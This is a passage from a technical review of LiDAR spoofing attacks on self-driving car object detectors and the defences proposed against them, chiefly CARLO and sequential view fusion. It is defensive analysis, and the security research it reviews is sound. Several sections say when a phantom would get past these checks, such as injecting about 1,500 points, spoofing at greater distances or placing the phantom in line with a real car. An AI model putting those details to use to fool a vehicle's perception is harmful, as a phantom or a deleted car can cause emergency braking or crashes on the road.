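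At an average error of about 10 cm, the ASR was still around 70%, so an attacker evidently doesn't need an exact copy of a car. The ASR fell faster for PointRCNN than for the other two detectors, which Sun's team took as more evidence that point-based features are robust. A simpler possible explanation is that many displaced points stay within the same 16 cm column in PointPillars, whereas PointRCNN works directly with the changed coordinates. That would make PointRCNN more sensitive to distorted shapes, but it wouldn't show that PointRCNN can recognise when a car is in an impossible place.

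### Accuracy and vulnerability during training

Sun and colleagues saved copies of PointPillars and PointRCNN at several stages of training, measured the average precision (AP) of each copy and attacked it. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with AP until training converged, so the more accurate copies were easier to fool, contrary to what we might expect.

They argued that the networks learn nothing about occlusion during training, so they rely increasingly on patterns that phantoms share with real cars. This fits the experiments with moved cars, but some of the correlation between AP and ASR is unavoidable. At the start of training, a network detects almost nothing, real or false, so its AP and ASR are both low. As it learns to find cars with few points, both must rise unless it also learns when such cars are implausible.

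The result therefore shows that ordinary training doesn't remove the flaw. The copies of each detector had the same design and differed only in how long they had trained, so the result doesn't show that a higher AP makes one finished detector more vulnerable than another. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar tendency among finished detectors. They suspect a training method called ground-truth sampling, which pastes labelled cars into other scans much as an attacker would.

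### Adversarial training

Ordinary scans contain no phantoms, so one remedy is to add some during training. In adversarial training, developers attack a network while it is learning and train it to give the right answer anyway. The standard version is for classifiers and covers only small input changes within a mathematical bound. LiDAR spoofing has no such bound because the attacker's equipment sets the limits, so Sun and colleagues tried a simpler version. They simulated 100 new traces of 60 points each and inserted two, chosen at random, into every KITTI training scan, in places where nothing blocked the view. Then they trained PointPillars and PointRCNN on the altered scans and repeated the 60-point attack.

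| Detector | ASR before | ASR after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PointPillars | 83.6% | 70.1% |
| PointRCNN | 88.3% | 79.7% |

The attack still succeeded in most scans, and both detectors lost more than 10% of their accuracy on KITTI's hard cars, many of which are heavily occluded. Sun's team judged that loss unacceptable in a real driving system. They attributed the modest fall in attack success rate to the detectors becoming worse at detecting occluded cars in general, rather than learning to recognise phantoms.

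A small calculation shows why the two effects go together. Suppose a network cannot distinguish a real occluded car from a phantom with the same points, because it ignores the occluder. If the training data contain the pattern a times as a real car and b times as a phantom, the network has to give all of them the same confidence p. Under the usual logarithmic loss, it pays

L(p) = −a ln p − b ln(1 − p),

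which is smallest at p = a/(a + b). With equal numbers of each, the best it can do is 0.5 for both. Adding more phantoms lowers the confidence further, but for real cars as much as for false ones. Only a network that uses the occluder, or the distance, can give the two different scores.

The experiment shows only that two detector designs did not learn occlusion correctly from this training, which is narrower than the conclusion of Sun's team that current designs cannot learn it. The team tried a single mixture, with 100 traces and two phantoms per scan. They also describe placing the phantoms in unobstructed locations but give no limit on distance. A full car's rear returns about 60 points at 45 m, so a phantom placed that far away could look like a real distant car. Training a detector to reject it would reduce accuracy on real cars even if the detector accounted for distance perfectly.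 A fairer test would put phantoms only where they are physically impossible and include matching real cars at plausible locations.

### Defences borrowed from image recognition

Apollo 5.0 turns the point cloud into an image-like grid, so Sun and colleagues could also try two existing defences designed for images. Feature squeezing removes fine detail from the input, here by replacing each value with the median of its neighbourhood. ME-Net randomly deletes part of the input and reconstructs it from the overall structure of the rest. Both should erase the small, carefully tuned disturbances that typically fool image classifiers.

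In a test on 100 validation scans, feature squeezing did not remove the phantoms effectively. ME-Net did, but it also made the detector miss real objects it had previously found, which could be more dangerous than the attack. This is unsurprising, because the points of a phantom made from an occluded car form the same pattern as a real car's, and a filter that uses only that pattern cannot distinguish the two.

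### Two traces from the laboratory

Almost all of these results come from digital insertion. Sun and colleagues physically produced only two carefully controlled traces, one of 140 points and one of 47, by sending light into a Velodyne VLP-16 sensor in their laboratory. They then inserted the points the sensor recorded into KITTI's labelled scans. Together, the two traces achieved an attack success rate of 87.68% on Apollo 5.0, 98.12% on PointPillars and 74.91% on PointRCNN.

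These traces show that real equipment, despite its errors in timing and position, can produce a pattern the detectors accept. Two traces are too few to justify figures with two decimal places. PointRCNN's figure, for example, could mean that both traces worked in three quarters of the scans, or that one nearly always worked and the other worked half the time.

Another problem is that Sun's team measured the attacker's capability on a VLP-16, which has 16 beams spaced 2° apart, but simulated the attack on KITTI scans, which come from a 64-beam sensor. Cao and colleagues had pointed out that a 64-beam sensor takes about as long as a 16-beam one to fire all its beams, so the same equipment could not reach more than 16 rows of the denser scan. Sun's team list limits on the number of points and their horizontal angle, but not on the number of rows. A 16-row limit would probably rule out few of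 their traces, since the rear of a car more than about 13 m away covers 16 rows or fewer in the original scan.

Nobody had yet tested the attack on a moving vehicle. Sun's team explain on their project website, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception* (2020), that road tests were too expensive. Digital insertion assumes perfect aim, but an attacker on the road would have to keep the light on a small sensor as the distance and angle changed. The phantom would also have to last, because Apollo combines detections from consecutive scans before it decides where obstacles are, as Cao and colleagues describe. The ASR only measures success on single scans. KITTI's scans are separate, so they cannot show whether a phantom that appears in 85% of unrelated scans would persist through a second of driving or flicker.

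According to the website, the attack should also transfer to any detector with a similar design. The three detectors come from different families, so this prediction is reasonable for 2020, when Apollo 5.0 was Baidu's latest version and PointPillars and PointRCNN were among the leading published methods.

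## CARLO: checking whether beams pass through a car

A real car 8 m ahead would stop about 1,900 beams, but a phantom there blocks only a small share of them, and the scan records where the rest ended. Sun and colleagues used this evidence to build a defence called CARLO, loosely short for occlusion-aware hierarchy anomaly detection.

CARLO checks each box the detector outputs against the point cloud and deletes the box if too many beams have passed through it. Developers can add CARLO to an existing detector without retraining the detector or knowing how it works. Sun's team found no comparable check in Apollo or Autoware. They limited the defence to software because new sensors would be expensive, and they assumed that an attacker might know how both the detector and the defence work.

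### Free cells inside the box

The more thorough of CARLO's two tests is free-space detection. It divides the frustum (the widening volume seen from the sensor through the outline of the box) into cubes with sides of 0.25 m, and marks all of them as occupied. Then it follows each beam from the sensor to the point where the beam ended, and marks every cell along the way as free. The test score is the free share of the box:

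f = free cells in the box / all cells in the box

A box 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high contains about 600 cells. If the car is real, beams enter the box but stop at the near surface. The free cells are mostly air around the bodywork, such as the space above the bonnet. No beam reaches the interior or the far side, so those cells stay marked as occupied and f is low.

A phantom scores close to 1 because a single beam passing through a cell is enough to mark it as free. At 8 m, more than 40 beams of a 64-beam sensor pass through the face of one cell. If sixty spoofed points are spread over the rear of a car, they block about 3% of the beams, or one or two per cell, and the rest get through.

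To test whether f separates real cars from phantoms, Sun and colleagues computed it for the cars in KITTI's training set and for 600 newly simulated phantoms. The highest value for a real car, b, was below the lowest value for a phantom, a. They repeated the comparison with boxes that were off by as much as KITTI's scoring allows (an IoU of 0.7), since detectors rarely place a box perfectly. The two groups still did not overlap, so CARLO uses a threshold halfway between them, (a + b)/2.

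The test is slow. A beam that ends 30 m away crosses at least 120 cells, so following 1,900 such beams takes more than 200,000 steps. The test took about 100 ms per vehicle on a desktop processor, which is the full time between scans for a sensor that turns ten times a second.

### Points behind the box

Laser penetration detection is a faster test that counts points instead of following beams. Every point in the frustum is in front of the box, inside it or behind it. A point behind the box belongs to a beam that went through, so the test computes

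g = points behind the box / all points in the frustum

The following figures are an illustration based on the point counts for a car's rear at different distances, with a few beams passing through the windows of each real car:

| Detected car | Points in front | Points inside | Points behind | g |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real car at 8 m | 0 | 1,850 | 50 | 0.03 |
| Phantom at 8 m with 60 spoofed points | 0 | 100 | 1,800 | 0.95 |
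| Real car at 16 m, two thirds hidden | 320 | 155 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Real car at 40 m | 0 | 76 | 2 | 0.03 |

(The phantom's 100 inside points are the 60 spoofed ones and 40 from the road.)

The hidden car passes the check because its occluder stops 320 of the 480 beams before they reach the box. The points from those beams count in the denominator of g but not in the numerator, which keeps g low. The occluder also keeps f low, since beams that never reach the box cannot mark its cells as free. If an attacker copies only the hidden car's visible points to a clear spot 8 m ahead, there is no occluder to stop the beams, and both scores are high.

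The distant car passes the check because g is a proportion. Only 78 beams head towards the car, but nearly all of them stop there. When the same points appear at 8 m, g rises to around 0.95. CARLO therefore doesn't need a table of how many points a car should return at each distance.

This test took about 5 ms per box on a graphics processor, which can also handle many boxes at once.

### Road points, open sky and the order of the tests

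g separated real cars from phantoms as cleanly as f did when the boxes were perfectly placed, but the two groups overlapped when the boxes had realistic errors. Sun and colleagues traced the overlap to points on the ground.

A small error in the height of the box's floor may explain this. Suppose the sensor is 1.7 m above a level road and a phantom's box begins 8 m away. More than a third of all the beams, nearly 700, cross the lowest 56 cm of the box's near face and hit the road within the length of the box. If the floor is a few centimetres above the road, these beams leave through it and their points count as behind the box. Placing the floor a few centimetres below the road makes the same points count as inside, which reduces the phantom's g from 0.95 to about 0.6.

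Errors in the box can also raise g for a real car. If the box is 28 cm too far to one side, which is about the most that KITTI's scoring allows, it includes a strip of empty space beside the car. About a sixth of the beams in the frustum then miss the car and land farther down the road, which raises g from 0.03 to about 0.2.

Open sky causes a different problem, because a beam that hits nothing returns no echo and leaves no point. If the phantom is on the brow of a hill, 1,700 of the 1,800 beams that pass through it might go into the sky. Only 200 points then remain in the frustum, 100 of them behind the box, so g is 0.5. The sky also lowers f, because CARLO follows beams only to recorded points, so a beam without an echo marks no cells as free. Beams from a roof-mounted sensor slope slightly down towards most cars, so this should matter mainly on slopes and for tall vehicles.

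CARLO deals with the overlap by using g only for clear cases. Let a′ be the lowest g of any phantom and b′ the highest g of any real car, with a′ now smaller than b′. The procedure for each box is:

1. Compute g. If it is below a′ − ε, where ε is a small safety margin, keep the box.
2. If g is above b′ + ε, delete the box.
3. If g is in between, compute f. Keep the box if f is below (a + b)/2 and delete it otherwise.

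On average this took 8.5 ms per vehicle. If every box needs the 5 ms test and a share p also needs the 100 ms test, then 5 + 100p = 8.5, so p = 3.5%. That means about one box in 29 was doubtful enough to need the slow test.

At 8.5 ms per vehicle, checking ten vehicles one after another would take 85 ms, although the fast test can run in parallel. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, evaluated a separate implementation of CARLO's two tests. The point-counting test took 0.50 seconds per scan and the free-cell test 2.46 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for a detector with no defence. The tests ran separately, without the ordering that lets most boxes skip the slow test, so these figures don't contradict the 8.5 ms, but they suggest that CARLO's speed depends heavily on how well engineers implement it.

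### Results against the original attack

Sun and colleagues repeated their attack on all three detectors with CARLO in place, using the same 200 traces at 5 to 8 m. They had set the thresholds on KITTI's training scans, so they measured success on the validation and test scans. The mean attack success rate fell from about 80% to about 5.5%. At the full budget of 200 points, it fell from more than 95% to less than 9.5%.

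CARLO's recall, the share of reported phantoms that it deleted, was around 95%. This roughly agrees with the success rates, since if a detector reports 80% of phantoms and CARLO deletes 95% of those, 4% of all phantoms remain.

The test was not fully independent of the tuning, because half of the 200 traces came from the same simulation program that produced the 600 phantoms used to set the thresholds. The other half came from real cars in the validation scans, so they are the fairer test.

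Sun's team attributed the remaining successes to the detector placing its box badly around the phantom, which shifted f and g towards the values of a real car. The team considered these errors random and therefore hard to exploit. If they are random, an attacker who keeps trying would get a phantom past CARLO about once in 18 scans, or roughly every two seconds. A system that combines detections over time would probably discard such isolated boxes. But an attacker would pick the best trace, and a mean over 200 traces doesn't show whether some of them reliably produce a badly placed box.

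CARLO also had to leave the detectors' ordinary accuracy intact. The table shows average precision for cars on KITTI's validation set:

| Detector and difficulty | Original | Under attack | With CARLO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointPillars, easy | 86.56 | 74.06 | 86.57 |
| PointPillars, moderate | 76.87 | 56.69 | 78.60 |
| PointPillars, hard | 72.09 | 53.98 | 73.55 |
| PointRCNN, easy | 88.80 | 84.51 | 88.91 |
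| PointRCNN, moderate | 78.58 | 71.17 | 78.61 |
| PointRCNN, hard | 77.64 | 68.06 | 77.63 |

Phantoms reduce average precision because each one is a false detection, and phantoms with higher confidence scores reduce it more. On cars of moderate difficulty, PointPillars lost 20 points of average precision, while PointRCNN lost about seven. This fits the earlier finding that PointPillars generally gives phantoms higher confidence scores.

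With CARLO, accuracy matched or slightly exceeded the original in every row except the last, where it fell by 0.01. Sun's team attributed the gains to CARLO deleting some false detections that had nothing to do with an attack. One detector, for example, had mistaken a flower bed for a vehicle.

*Exorcising ''Wraith''* reported less favourable results for CARLO. On unattacked scans, CARLO lowered the average precision of PointPillars from 72.34 to between 67.92 and 72.03, depending on the test and the threshold. This version used one fixed threshold per test, between 0.6 and 0.8, and its free-cell test, as the paper describes it, checks whether a cell contains points, not whether a beam has crossed it. The results are therefore weak evidence against the original design, but they show that a cruder version can reduce accuracy.

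### Real cars that CARLO deletes

Deleting a real car is potentially worse than accepting a phantom, because the self-driving vehicle may then hit the real car. Sun and colleagues report that at least 99.5% of the boxes CARLO deleted were phantoms. They checked the rest by hand and found that all were real vehicles at least 40 m away.

The 0.5% error share depends on how many phantoms there are to delete. This experiment put one phantom in every scan, and CARLO deleted about 0.76 phantoms per scan. At that rate, the share means CARLO deletes one real car in about 260 scans, or one every 26 seconds at ten scans a second. Without an attacker, CARLO would make similar mistakes but have no phantoms to delete. The accuracy table is better evidence that CARLO removes enough other false detections to outweigh these mistakes.

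The errors were all distant cars, which makes sense because the rear of a car at 40 m spans only about five rows of the scan. If the box is slightly too tall, one row can pass over the roof and land behind the car, and that row contains about a fifth of the points.

Sun's team argued that a car 40 m away does not affect immediate driving decisions. That is reasonable in a city but less so at motorway speeds. Even at those speeds, missing the car in one scan would matter little, since it would probably reappear in the next. It would be dangerous if CARLO deleted the same car in scan after scan, but KITTI's scans are separate, so they cannot be used to measure how often that happens.

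An attacker could also try to make CARLO delete real objects. *You Can't See Me* (2022) examines attacks that remove genuine points from a scan, and reports that CARLO increases the number of objects missed beyond those the detector misses. A real car that has lost most of its points looks like a sparse phantom.

### Other objects and other sensors

Sun and colleagues developed and tested CARLO for cars, and it works less well on small objects. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020), which presents another defence, compared genuine pedestrians with spoofed ones 6 m ahead and found that their values of g overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. It also compared 60 pedestrians with all their points to the same pedestrians thinned to 60 points, and f was 0 for most of both groups. A pedestrian's box is only a few cells wide, so even a small number of points can fill it.

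A change of sensor may be a bigger problem. In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested CARLO with PointPillars on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with a 32-beam sensor. CARLO raised an alarm in 47% to 48% of unattacked scans and 48% to 54% of attacked ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of an attack. Cho's team blamed CARLO's reliance on boxes, which often fit objects poorly.

The set-up partly explains this result. An alarm applied to a whole scan, so a scan with many boxes had many chances of a false alarm. In the experiment with sparse phantoms, Cho and colleagues report that the attack succeeded less than 21% of the time, so most attacked scans contained no phantom for CARLO to delete. Neither point explains why CARLO also did no better than chance against denser phantoms, which fooled the detector 96% to 97% of the time. Developers would at least need to set new thresholds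 for each combination of sensor and detector, and it is unclear whether that would be enough.

### Attacks designed to get past CARLO

CARLO has a strong argument in its favour that does not depend on any experiment. A beam normally contributes one point, so a spoofed point accounts for one beam that would otherwise have gone through. If an attacker injects N points and M beams cross the box, then, ignoring the road and the sky,

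g ≈ 1 − N/M

With 200 points and 1,900 beams, g is about 0.89 however the attacker arranges the points. The free-cell test is nearly as hard for the attacker to pass. A cell counts as free unless the attacker blocks all of the 40 or more beams that cross it. Packed as tightly as the beams allow, 200 points could close off four or five of the roughly 40 cells on the near face of the box, along with the cells behind them. That would leave f at nearly 0.9.

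The remaining weak point is the box, because the detector chooses it and both tests depend on it. Sun and colleagues first tried Adv-LiDAR, the optimised attack on Apollo, without adapting it to the defence. Its success rate on Apollo 5.0 fell from more than 95% to less than 5%. The defence did slightly better here than against copied cars, probably because Adv-LiDAR tended to raise its traces a little off the ground, which isolated them from their surroundings and made them easier to catch.

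The team then adapted Adv-LiDAR to attack the box. They reasoned that an attacker can do little about the amount of free space but might persuade the detector to draw a smaller box. The optimiser looked for the rotation θ and shift τ that minimised

L(θ, τ) + λ · V(θ, τ)

Here L is Adv-LiDAR's original loss, V is the volume of the box the detector draws around the trace, and λ sets the weight given to shrinking the box.

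This attack failed too. Sun's team explained that the optimiser could only rotate and shift the trace as a whole, which barely changed the size of the box. A detector sizes a box mainly from how the points are arranged relative to one another, which stayed the same.

The test was narrow because the optimiser could not move points individually, drop some of them or change the shape of the trace, although Sun's team assumed that an attacker could control each point's position. They also ran the test on only one detector, Apollo 5.0.

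Box size was also a questionable target for the attack. A smaller box has fewer cells, but fewer of them are free. If a box shrinks from 600 cells to 300 and the free cells fall from 570 to 285, f stays at 0.95. Shrinking helps an attacker only if it removes a larger share of the free cells than of the occupied ones. The phantoms that got past CARLO in the main experiment did so because their boxes were in the wrong place, so an attack that tried to misplace the box would have been a more demanding test. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that they had designed the adaptive attacks themselves and that other researchers might find stronger ones.

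### When the phantom blocks enough beams

CARLO cannot reject a phantom that blocks as many beams as a real car. According to Sun and colleagues, this takes around 1,500 points for a front-near vehicle, provided the attacker places them where a real car's points would be. The formula for g gives a similar answer, since blocking 1,500 of 1,900 beams makes g about 0.21, roughly the value for a real car whose box is 28 cm too far to one side.

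The limit falls quickly with distance because fewer beams cross the box. The rear of a car 25 m away returns only about 200 points, so the attacker's original budget is enough to fill it. Sun's team tested CARLO only at 5 to 8 m. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* retested it against 200-point phantoms at 30 m and found that it performed close to random guessing.

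Evading CARLO is even easier for an attacker who can rewrite the scan. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) considers vehicles that share their scans, where a dishonest sender can invent a car and delete the points behind it. CARLO was again close to random guessing when no beams passed through the fabricated car. A roadside spoofer can't simply delete those points, because it has to override each beam's real return separately.

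In 2020, Sun's team wrote on their project website, *The Phantom of LiDAR-based Perception*, that injecting so many points would not be practical in the near future, though later equipment injected more than 1,500. They also argued that if an attacker did manage it, no software working on the point cloud could tell the phantom from a real car, and the vehicle should brake. Braking is right when the vehicle cannot rule out a real obstacle 8 m ahead, but it is also the emergency stop that the attacker intended to cause.

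## Sequential view fusion: using the sensor's own view

CARLO deletes phantoms after the detector has reported them, so the detector remains as easy to fool as before. To fix the detector itself, Sun and colleagues also proposed giving it the scan in the front view, often called the range view, which arranges the point cloud as an image from the sensor's position. Each row of the image is a beam height, each column is a direction, and each pixel records how far that beam travelled.

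### From points to pixels

With the sensor at the origin and the x-axis pointing forward, a point (x, y, z) falls in column c and row r:

c = ⌊arctan(y/x) / Δα⌋
r = ⌊arctan(z/√(x² + y²)) / Δε⌋

Here Δα and Δε are the sensor's horizontal and vertical steps, and the brackets round down to a whole number. With steps of 0.17° and 0.42°, the point (8, 1, −0.5) falls in column 41, counted from straight ahead, and row −9, counted from the horizontal. The point (40, 5, −2.5) is five times as far away in the same direction and falls in the same pixel. A scan normally contains only one of the two, because the nearer surface would block the beam. The image can therefore hold everything the sensor measured. Wilson (2024) also points out this advantage in *What Matters in Range View 3D Object Detection*.

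In the front view, an occluded car appears right beside its occluder. In the earlier example, one car is 8 m straight ahead and a second is at 16 m, with only a strip 60 cm wide visible. Seen from above, the two cars are 8 m apart, or 50 of PointPillars' 16 cm columns. In the front view, the strip is about 12 pixels wide and starts at the nearer car's edge, so a 3 × 3 filter, the size PointPillars uses, can cover parts of both cars at once.

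The distances in neighbouring pixels also differ between a real occluded car and a phantom. Where the occluder cuts off a real car, the pixels next to the visible strip are closer to the sensor (8 m) than the strip itself (16 m). If an attacker copies the strip to an open spot 8 m ahead, the pixels on both sides are farther away than the strip, because they show the road or other background behind the phantom. A network could learn this difference from adjacent pixels.

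Sparse phantoms look wrong in the front view for another reason. A real car's rear at 8 m fills about 1,900 pixels, nearly all of which record a distance of around 8 m. If 60 spoofed points cover the same area, they fill only about 3% of its pixels, and the rest show the background. Each spoofed point then has an average of 0.25 spoofed neighbours among the eight surrounding pixels, and even with 200 points the average is below one. In 3D space, by contrast, the background points are metres behind the phantom, so the spoofed points form a separate, car-shaped cluster.

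An attacker could avoid the gaps by packing the points as tightly as the beams allow. But 200 points would then form a strip less than 20 cm wide at 8 m, still with no occluder beside it.

### Why adding the view was not enough

The front view makes occlusion easier to recognise but cars harder to find. Unlike the overhead view, it shows distant cars smaller than near ones. The 2024 review *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* describes front-view detection as more susceptible to changes in scale and occlusion than other LiDAR methods. Sun and colleagues note that LaserNet, a 2019 detector that uses only the front view, was less accurate than the leading designs of the time.

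One compromise is to use both views, as two earlier published designs did. MV3D (2017) combines the front view, the overhead view and camera images. MVF (multi-view fusion, 2019) builds on PointPillars. It groups the points in 3D space and again in narrow frustums in the front view, then combines the features from both groupings. Sun's team rebuilt both designs on PointPillars, leaving out MV3D's camera input, and trained them on KITTI.

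Both rebuilt detectors were about as accurate as PointPillars or better, but the attack with copied cars succeeded as often as before. To find out why, the team set the front-view features to zero. Average precision (AP) fell only slightly, so the detectors were making most of their decisions from the 3D or overhead features, which have the original flaw.

MVF's AP on KITTI's hard cars was 3.6 points higher than that of PointPillars. Many of those cars are heavily occluded, so the front view probably helped MVF find them. But it evidently did not help MVF reject copies of such cars without their occluders. Like the original detectors, MVF was trained on scans without phantoms, which did little to teach it to check for an occluder.

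### Scoring each point before detection

Sun and colleagues concluded that they had to force the detector to use the front view, and designed sequential view fusion (SVF) to do so. SVF processes the views one after the other, whereas MV3D and MVF process them in parallel, and training determines how much each view counts.

A segmentation network first scores every pixel in the front view from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that its point belongs to a vehicle. Its general design comes from LU-Net, a published network for this task. Segmentation is easier than detection because the network doesn't have to separate one car from another or work out a car's size and heading. It also largely avoids the weakness of front-view detectors because it never has to draw a box.

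SVF then uses the projection formula to match each 3D point to its pixel, and attaches the pixel's score to the point. Each point, which had three coordinates and an intensity, now has the score as a fifth number. Finally, an ordinary detector searches the augmented point cloud for vehicles and draws boxes around them. The team built one version with PointPillars and another with PointRCNN, and expected most other detectors to work too.

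Sun's team repeated the zeroing test on SVF, this time zeroing the scores. The results indicated that SVF relied more on front-view information than the earlier designs did.

SVF worked where MVF did not, even though its training scans contained no phantoms either. A likely reason is that its segmentation network receives only the front view, so it cannot pick out a car-shaped cluster in 3D space and ignore the background pixels around each spoofed point. In its training data, vehicle pixels at 8 m nearly always have other vehicle pixels beside them, so isolated ones should get low scores. The detector learns from ordinary scans that a high score is a strong sign of a vehicle. This explanation fits the zeroing tests, but nobody has tested it directly.

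### Attack success and accuracy

Sun and colleagues attacked both versions of SVF with the same copied and simulated cars. The mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from about 80% to about 2.3%. At the full budget of 200 points, it fell from more than 95% to less than 4.5%.

The team describes SVF's mean ASR of 2.3% as about 2.2 times better than CARLO's 5.5%. The two means are not quite comparable, because CARLO's covers three detectors, including Apollo 5.0, while SVF's covers only PointPillars and PointRCNN. SVF's attack test also included KITTI's training scans, which the team left out of CARLO's. These made up about a quarter of the scans in SVF's test, and SVF could have an advantage on them because it had trained on them. The difference between 2.3% and 5.5% is therefore weaker evidence than the fall from 80%, which is far too large for these differences in testing to explain.

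SVF achieved this at some cost in accuracy. The table shows AP for cars on KITTI's validation scans, without an attack:

| Detector | Easy | Moderate | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointPillars | 86.56 | 76.87 | 72.09 |
| PointPillars with MV3D | 85.67 | 77.12 | 71.65 |
| PointPillars with MVF | 86.77 | 79.15 | 75.72 |
| PointPillars with SVF | 85.93 | 74.12 | 70.19 |
| PointRCNN | 88.80 | 78.58 | 77.64 |
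| PointRCNN with SVF | 88.12 | 76.56 | 74.81 |

SVF lowered both detectors' scores by less than one point on easy cars but by 1.9 to 2.8 points on moderate and hard ones. The moderate and hard cars are more occluded, so SVF may be slightly too likely to reject real cars that are partly hidden. Sun's team checked the missed cars by hand and reports that none were in the front-near zone.

The team attributes the loss to training in two stages. The segmentation network's scores had a different distribution on the validation scans than on the training scans. Networks are usually more confident on data they have trained on, so the detector probably learned from cleaner scores than it later received. If so, a standard remedy is to split the training scans into parts and score each part with a network trained only on the others. The team instead suggests tuning the training more finely, and expects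 this to recover the lost accuracy because SVF has more capacity than the original detectors.

### Attacks on the segmentation network

Sun and colleagues also wanted to know whether an attacker with full knowledge of SVF could get past it. They could not test Adv-LiDAR, the optimised attack on Apollo, against a complete SVF system because SVF requires retraining and they had only Baidu's finished Apollo model, whose labels are incompatible with KITTI's. Instead, they fed traces that had fooled Apollo 5.0 to the segmentation network alone. The average score of the spoofed points stayed below 0.08, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles.

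This result is weak evidence about the two versions of SVF that the team built, because none of the 20 Adv-LiDAR traces fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN in the earlier transfer test, even without a defence. The scores would matter for an Apollo-based version of SVF, but the team did not train one.

The second test was an adaptive attack, in which the optimiser rotated a trace of N points by θ and shifted it by τ to make the average score as high as possible:

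maximise (1/N) Σ sᵢ(θ, τ)

Here sᵢ is the segmentation score of spoofed point i. No trace reached an average of 0.2.

This test has the same weakness as the adaptive test of CARLO, because the optimiser could only move the trace as a whole. It could not change the arrangement of the points, which should make a phantom look wrong in the front view. A more demanding test would have let the optimiser close the gaps between points, for example, or place them next to a real object that could pass for an occluder.

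The formula also leaves out the detector. The team's stated goal was to fool both parts of SVF, but the attack was designed only to raise the segmentation score, so it doesn't show how high that score must be before the detector reports a vehicle. Real vehicles average 0.73, but some that are far away or mostly hidden probably score much lower, and the detector still has to find them. If it accepts real cars with an average of 0.3, a phantom at 0.19 is much closer to success than the comparison with 0.73 suggests.

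Later work on segmentation gives some support to SVF. *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025) reports that attacks designed in 3D often lose much of their effect on front-view networks, because projection rounds off and distorts the adversarial points. But it found only one earlier study of attacks designed for the front view. Front-view segmentation may therefore seem robust partly because few people have seriously tried to break it.

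*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) has since made such an attempt. It uses an image generator to produce realistic front views that mislead a segmentation network, and the attack also works on networks the generator was not tuned against. Front-view segmentation is therefore not inherently secure, but this does not establish that a spoofer could defeat SVF, because the method generates an entire front view. With 200 points, a spoofer can change only about 0.15% of the roughly 135,000 pixels in a 64-beam scan with a horizontal step of 0.17°.

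### Retraining or a check after detection

Unlike CARLO, SVF scores points before there are any boxes, so the badly placed boxes that let some phantoms past CARLO can't affect SVF's scores. But CARLO is much easier to adopt, because developers who buy a detector as a finished product could not retrain it with SVF.

*Exorcising ''Wraith''* estimates that retraining for SVF would take 1.2 hours for PointPillars, 3.0 for PointRCNN and 5.0 for the more recent PV-RCNN. Its own add-on check took 0.41 to 0.77 hours to train and could then work with any of the three. The SVF estimates are the usual training times of the undefended detectors, so they leave out the segmentation network. They also apply to KITTI, which is a small dataset, but the paper concedes that the computation would be no problem for most self-driving companies. Repeating safety tests on a detector whose behaviour had changed would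 probably be a greater burden.

*Exorcising ''Wraith''* left SVF out of its comparison of defences because of the resources needed for retraining. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* rebuilt SVF and confirmed that it stops simple front-near phantoms, but found that it does not stop phantoms in line with a real car, because these fit the front view.

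SVF also runs a second neural network on every scan, and Sun and colleagues do not report how long this takes. They accept that SVF shares CARLO's limit of around 1,500 well-placed points, since a phantom that dense would also look like a real car in the front view.

A vehicle could use both SVF and CARLO, because SVF changes the detector and CARLO checks its output. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* also suggests combining SVF with its own check. Nobody has measured how well such a combination works, and the gain would depend on whether the two defences miss different phantoms.

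### Later front-view detectors

In 2020, the main reason not to rely on the front view alone was its lower accuracy, but that reason is now much weaker. *Small, Versatile and Mighty* (2024) compares detectors on vehicles in the Waymo Open Dataset. LaserNet has an AP of 52.11, and two versions of PointPillars have 62.2 and 71.56. The paper's own front-view detector reaches 73.08, not far below the 75.59 of Voxel-RCNN, which uses an overhead view. Wilson's design also improved on earlier front-view detectors, by 2.2% on the Waymo data, and processes ten scans a second.

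No one appears to have published a test of these newer detectors against spoofed points. The largest recent benchmark for such attacks, by Zhang and colleagues, covers nine detectors but lists none as a front-view design. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* includes three LiDAR-only detectors, which work on points, 3D columns or an overhead view.

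SVF's results give some reason to expect front-view detectors to resist sparse phantoms, since these detectors use the same image as SVF's segmentation network. But their task is harder because they must predict a whole car from its visible part, which is where the original detectors went wrong. The pixels can also store full 3D coordinates, as *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* explains, so a front-view detector could still learn to recognise cars mainly by their 3D shape, as MVF did. Repeating the test with moved cars would be an easy way to check.

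## Checks on shadows, point density and motion

CARLO and SVF both depend on how a vehicle blocks the sensor's beams. Later defences test a detected object against other physical evidence: the empty region behind a solid object, the number of points an object should return at its distance, and its position in earlier scans. Like CARLO, these checks don't require retraining the detector.

### The empty region behind an object

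*Shadow-Catcher* describes a system of the same name, built by Zhongyuan Hau's team at Imperial College London, that decides whether a detected object is real by checking the region behind it (its shadow). To check whether real objects have recognisable shadows, the team first examined 607 objects in 120 KITTI scans by hand and found shadows for 597. The exceptions included people standing directly in front of a vehicle.

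Shadow-Catcher calculates where the shadow should be from the detector's box. Looking down from above, it draws lines from the sensor through the box's four corners, and the two outermost lines form the sides of the shadow. The length is

ℓ = d · h / (H − h),

where d is the distance to the far end of the object, h is the object's height and H is the sensor's height. If the sensor is 1.73 m above the road, a car 1.5 m high whose far end is 12 m away has a shadow 78 m long. For a person as tall as the sensor, the formula gives no finite length, so the sensor's range sets the limit.

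The system then searches the lowest 20 cm of this region for points. Hau's team tried heights from 10 to 60 cm and found that 20 cm worked best, because a low search region excludes branches and road signs but still includes reflections from the road behind a phantom.

Real shadows often contain a few stray points, so Shadow-Catcher weights each point by its position. Let u be how far the point is along the shadow, from 0 at the near end to 1 at the far end. Let v be how far it is from the centre line, from 0 on the line to 1 at the side. The point's weight is

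w = 2^(−(u + v)/α),

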